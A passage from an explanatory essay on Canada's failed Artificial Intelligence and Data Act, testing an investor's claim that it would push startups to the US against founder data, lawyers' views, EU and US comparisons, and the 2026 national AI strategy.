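There is little sign of that. Lowey (2026), in *More Canadian-educated entrepreneurs leaving for the U.S. due to Canada’s business “charity*, reports figures that the investor Jesse Rodgers compiled on American technology companies with Canadian or Canadian-educated founders. From 2016 to 2022 his source list added 20 to 30 such companies a year. It added 60 in 2023, 93 in 2024 and 87 in 2025. The jump came while AIDA was before Parliament, as Jacobs might have expected, but it also coincided with the AI boom, which Rodgers thinks is part of the explanation. The number then stayed close to its peak in the year the bill died. (Rodgers concedes that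 the list catches recent companies more easily than old ones.)

Founders and lawyers also give other reasons for leaving. In January 2026 the Californian start-up programme Y Combinator briefly stopped investing in companies incorporated in Canada, then reversed the decision after a backlash. For *Y Combinator’s move to drop Canadian-incorporated startups hits a nerve up north*, Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) spoke to two Canadian founders in the programme who had incorporated in Delaware. One said it was easiest for future investors, and the other wanted the simplest legal route for a company that was still "just an idea". Chad Bayne, a Toronto technology lawyer, cited American tax rules that create extra paperwork for investors in foreign companies, and neither he nor the founders mentioned AI regulation.

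In Lowey's article, Charles Lammam, an economic policy specialist, blames Canada's regulatory burden, taxes and weak competition for discouraging new businesses, but he means regulation in general. The investor Arlene Dickinson gives a more direct explanation, saying that American investors usually write a move to the United States into the term sheet. If she is right, investors like Jacobs have considerable influence over where companies end up.

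His remark about reincorporation also has a legal problem. AIDA's duties depended on whether a company traded in AI across borders, not on where it was incorporated. Sookman warned that foreign companies offering AI in Canada would have to comply too. A Toronto start-up that set up a Delaware parent and kept selling to Canadian banks would have had the same duties. It might also have lost Canadian research tax credits, according to Bayne.

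A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. A young company usually sells at home first, so a Canadian start-up would have faced AIDA's costs early, while a Californian competitor could have stayed out of the Canadian market until it was large enough to afford a compliance department. Some founders might have moved their whole business for that reason. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't rule this out, because the law never took effect, but it suggests that capital and customers matter more.

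### What "interoperable" could mean

Jacobs told Torys that Canada should match the United States' rules. The United States still had no general AI law, but President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. According to Sookman, the order instructed agencies to develop safety standards for certain applications and focused on powerful general-purpose models that posed serious security risks.

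By "interoperable", Jacobs probably meant that Canadian duties should not be much heavier than American ones, which is a view about how strict the law should be as well as how compatible. He must have wanted more than for companies to be able to meet both countries' rules at once. AIDA would have met that standard fairly easily, because complying with it would not have put a company in breach of the American order. Matching American duties would also tie Canada to rules that change. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a Canadian act modelled on it would have lost its counterpart within about a year, and several states have passed AI laws of their own.

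The government looked more to Europe, and said several of its amendments would align AIDA with the European Union's AI Act. Sookman disputed how closely they matched. The EU planned to reserve its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those that posed systemic risks, initially models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Canadian amendments had no such threshold. He argued that a Canadian company with a small, fairly harmless model could have faced more duties at home than in either of its main export markets. This argument is the best support for Jacobs's complaint.

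### Other supporters and critics

Some people in the industry thought the bill would attract business. In April 2023 the Montreal AI institute Mila circulated an open letter urging MPs to pass AIDA before the summer. When Hemmadi reported on it, the letter had 78 signatories, including the heads of several technology companies and Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director. They called the bill "directionally sound" and argued that acting early would show businesses around the world that they could build or buy trustworthy AI in Canada. Champagne similarly warned in November that failing to pass the bill would create uncertainty and put investors off.

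Jacobs also thought that investors disliked uncertainty, but he blamed the bill for it. He was probably right about the first few years, when companies would have had a law without the regulations that explained it. Champagne's argument applies better to the period after that. The letter is also weaker evidence of support than it looks, because a Mila executive's email asking for signatures said that the minister had "solicited the support" of his advisory council. The email listed Hinton as a signatory, but Mila's spokesperson confirmed that he withdrew before publication. Hemmadi's article doesn't give a reason.

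Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research In Motion, wanted MPs to scrap AIDA. In his evidence to the industry committee, published by openparliament.ca, he objected that the bill created no independent, expert regulator and gave people no right to contest AI decisions about their insurance, school admissions or credit. He and Jacobs both disliked how the bill handled enforcement, but Jacobs thought the minister's discretion put companies at risk, while Balsillie thought the bill protected citizens too little. Balsillie, who is also an investor, rejected the idea that AI rules hold back innovation.

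At the other end of the debate, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, went much further than Jacobs. When the government launched a voluntary code for advanced AI in September 2023, Lütke refused to sign it and said that Canada should let other countries regulate (Hemmadi, 2023, *Brave steps, new world*).

Others objected to how the government had made the bill. Scassa later told MPs that AIDA "just appeared on the scene" in June 2022 without public consultation, and that the resulting misconceptions made it very difficult to move forward. The researchers Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber argued in 2025 that consultation had been poor and that the bill neglected workers. The November amendments put employment decisions first on the list of high-impact uses, which would have helped people whom an algorithm unfairly rejected or dismissed, but not people who lost their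 jobs because AI could do the work. Jacobs made neither complaint in his answer to Torys.

### After the bill

AIDA died with the rest of Bill C-27 in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. Scassa told the next Parliament's industry committee that the bill seemed unlikely to return, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*. The government had tabled it five months before ChatGPT appeared and had not prepared it for generative AI, she noted, and MPs were now asking her about AI agents.

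Scassa disputed the common belief that Canada has no AI regulation. Privacy law, human rights law and the rules of various professions and industries already apply to AI. But she said many AI-specific measures are voluntary, and the rules as a whole are hard to follow, especially for small companies. The bill's failure ended the proposed penalties Jacobs objected to, but left founders without the clear rules he had asked for.

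In June 2026 the government published a national strategy called AI for All. BLG (2026), a law firm, describes it as a deliberate move away from a single AI statute. The strategy relies on existing privacy, consumer protection, human rights and industry-specific law, with targeted reforms, public investment and AI infrastructure under Canadian control. This is fairly close to what Sookman argued for in 2023, which was to strengthen existing regulators instead of putting one department in charge.

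On 15 June the government also introduced Bill C-36, a new privacy law for the private sector. Geist (2026), in *Archive for June 15th, 2026*, criticized it for moving responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to an already overloaded commission. Companies that train or run AI on personal data may therefore have to deal with a new regulator.

Jacobs has made no known public statement since the Torys interview on the strategy, the privacy bill, or American or international AI rules. Parts of the strategy resemble requests he made in 2023, when he told RBC that the government should buy more from Canadian AI companies, encourage other Canadian firms to do the same, and use its size to secure computing power for businesses and researchers. Those requests concerned public support for the industry, so they don't show what he thinks of leaving AI to existing law.

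New rules may arrive one industry at a time. In October 2026, The Logic reported that Canada's banking regulator was considering new rules for AI risks. Even if the rules applied only to banks, they could affect Radical's companies, because a bank that is held responsible for the AI it uses will probably demand more testing and documentation from its suppliers.
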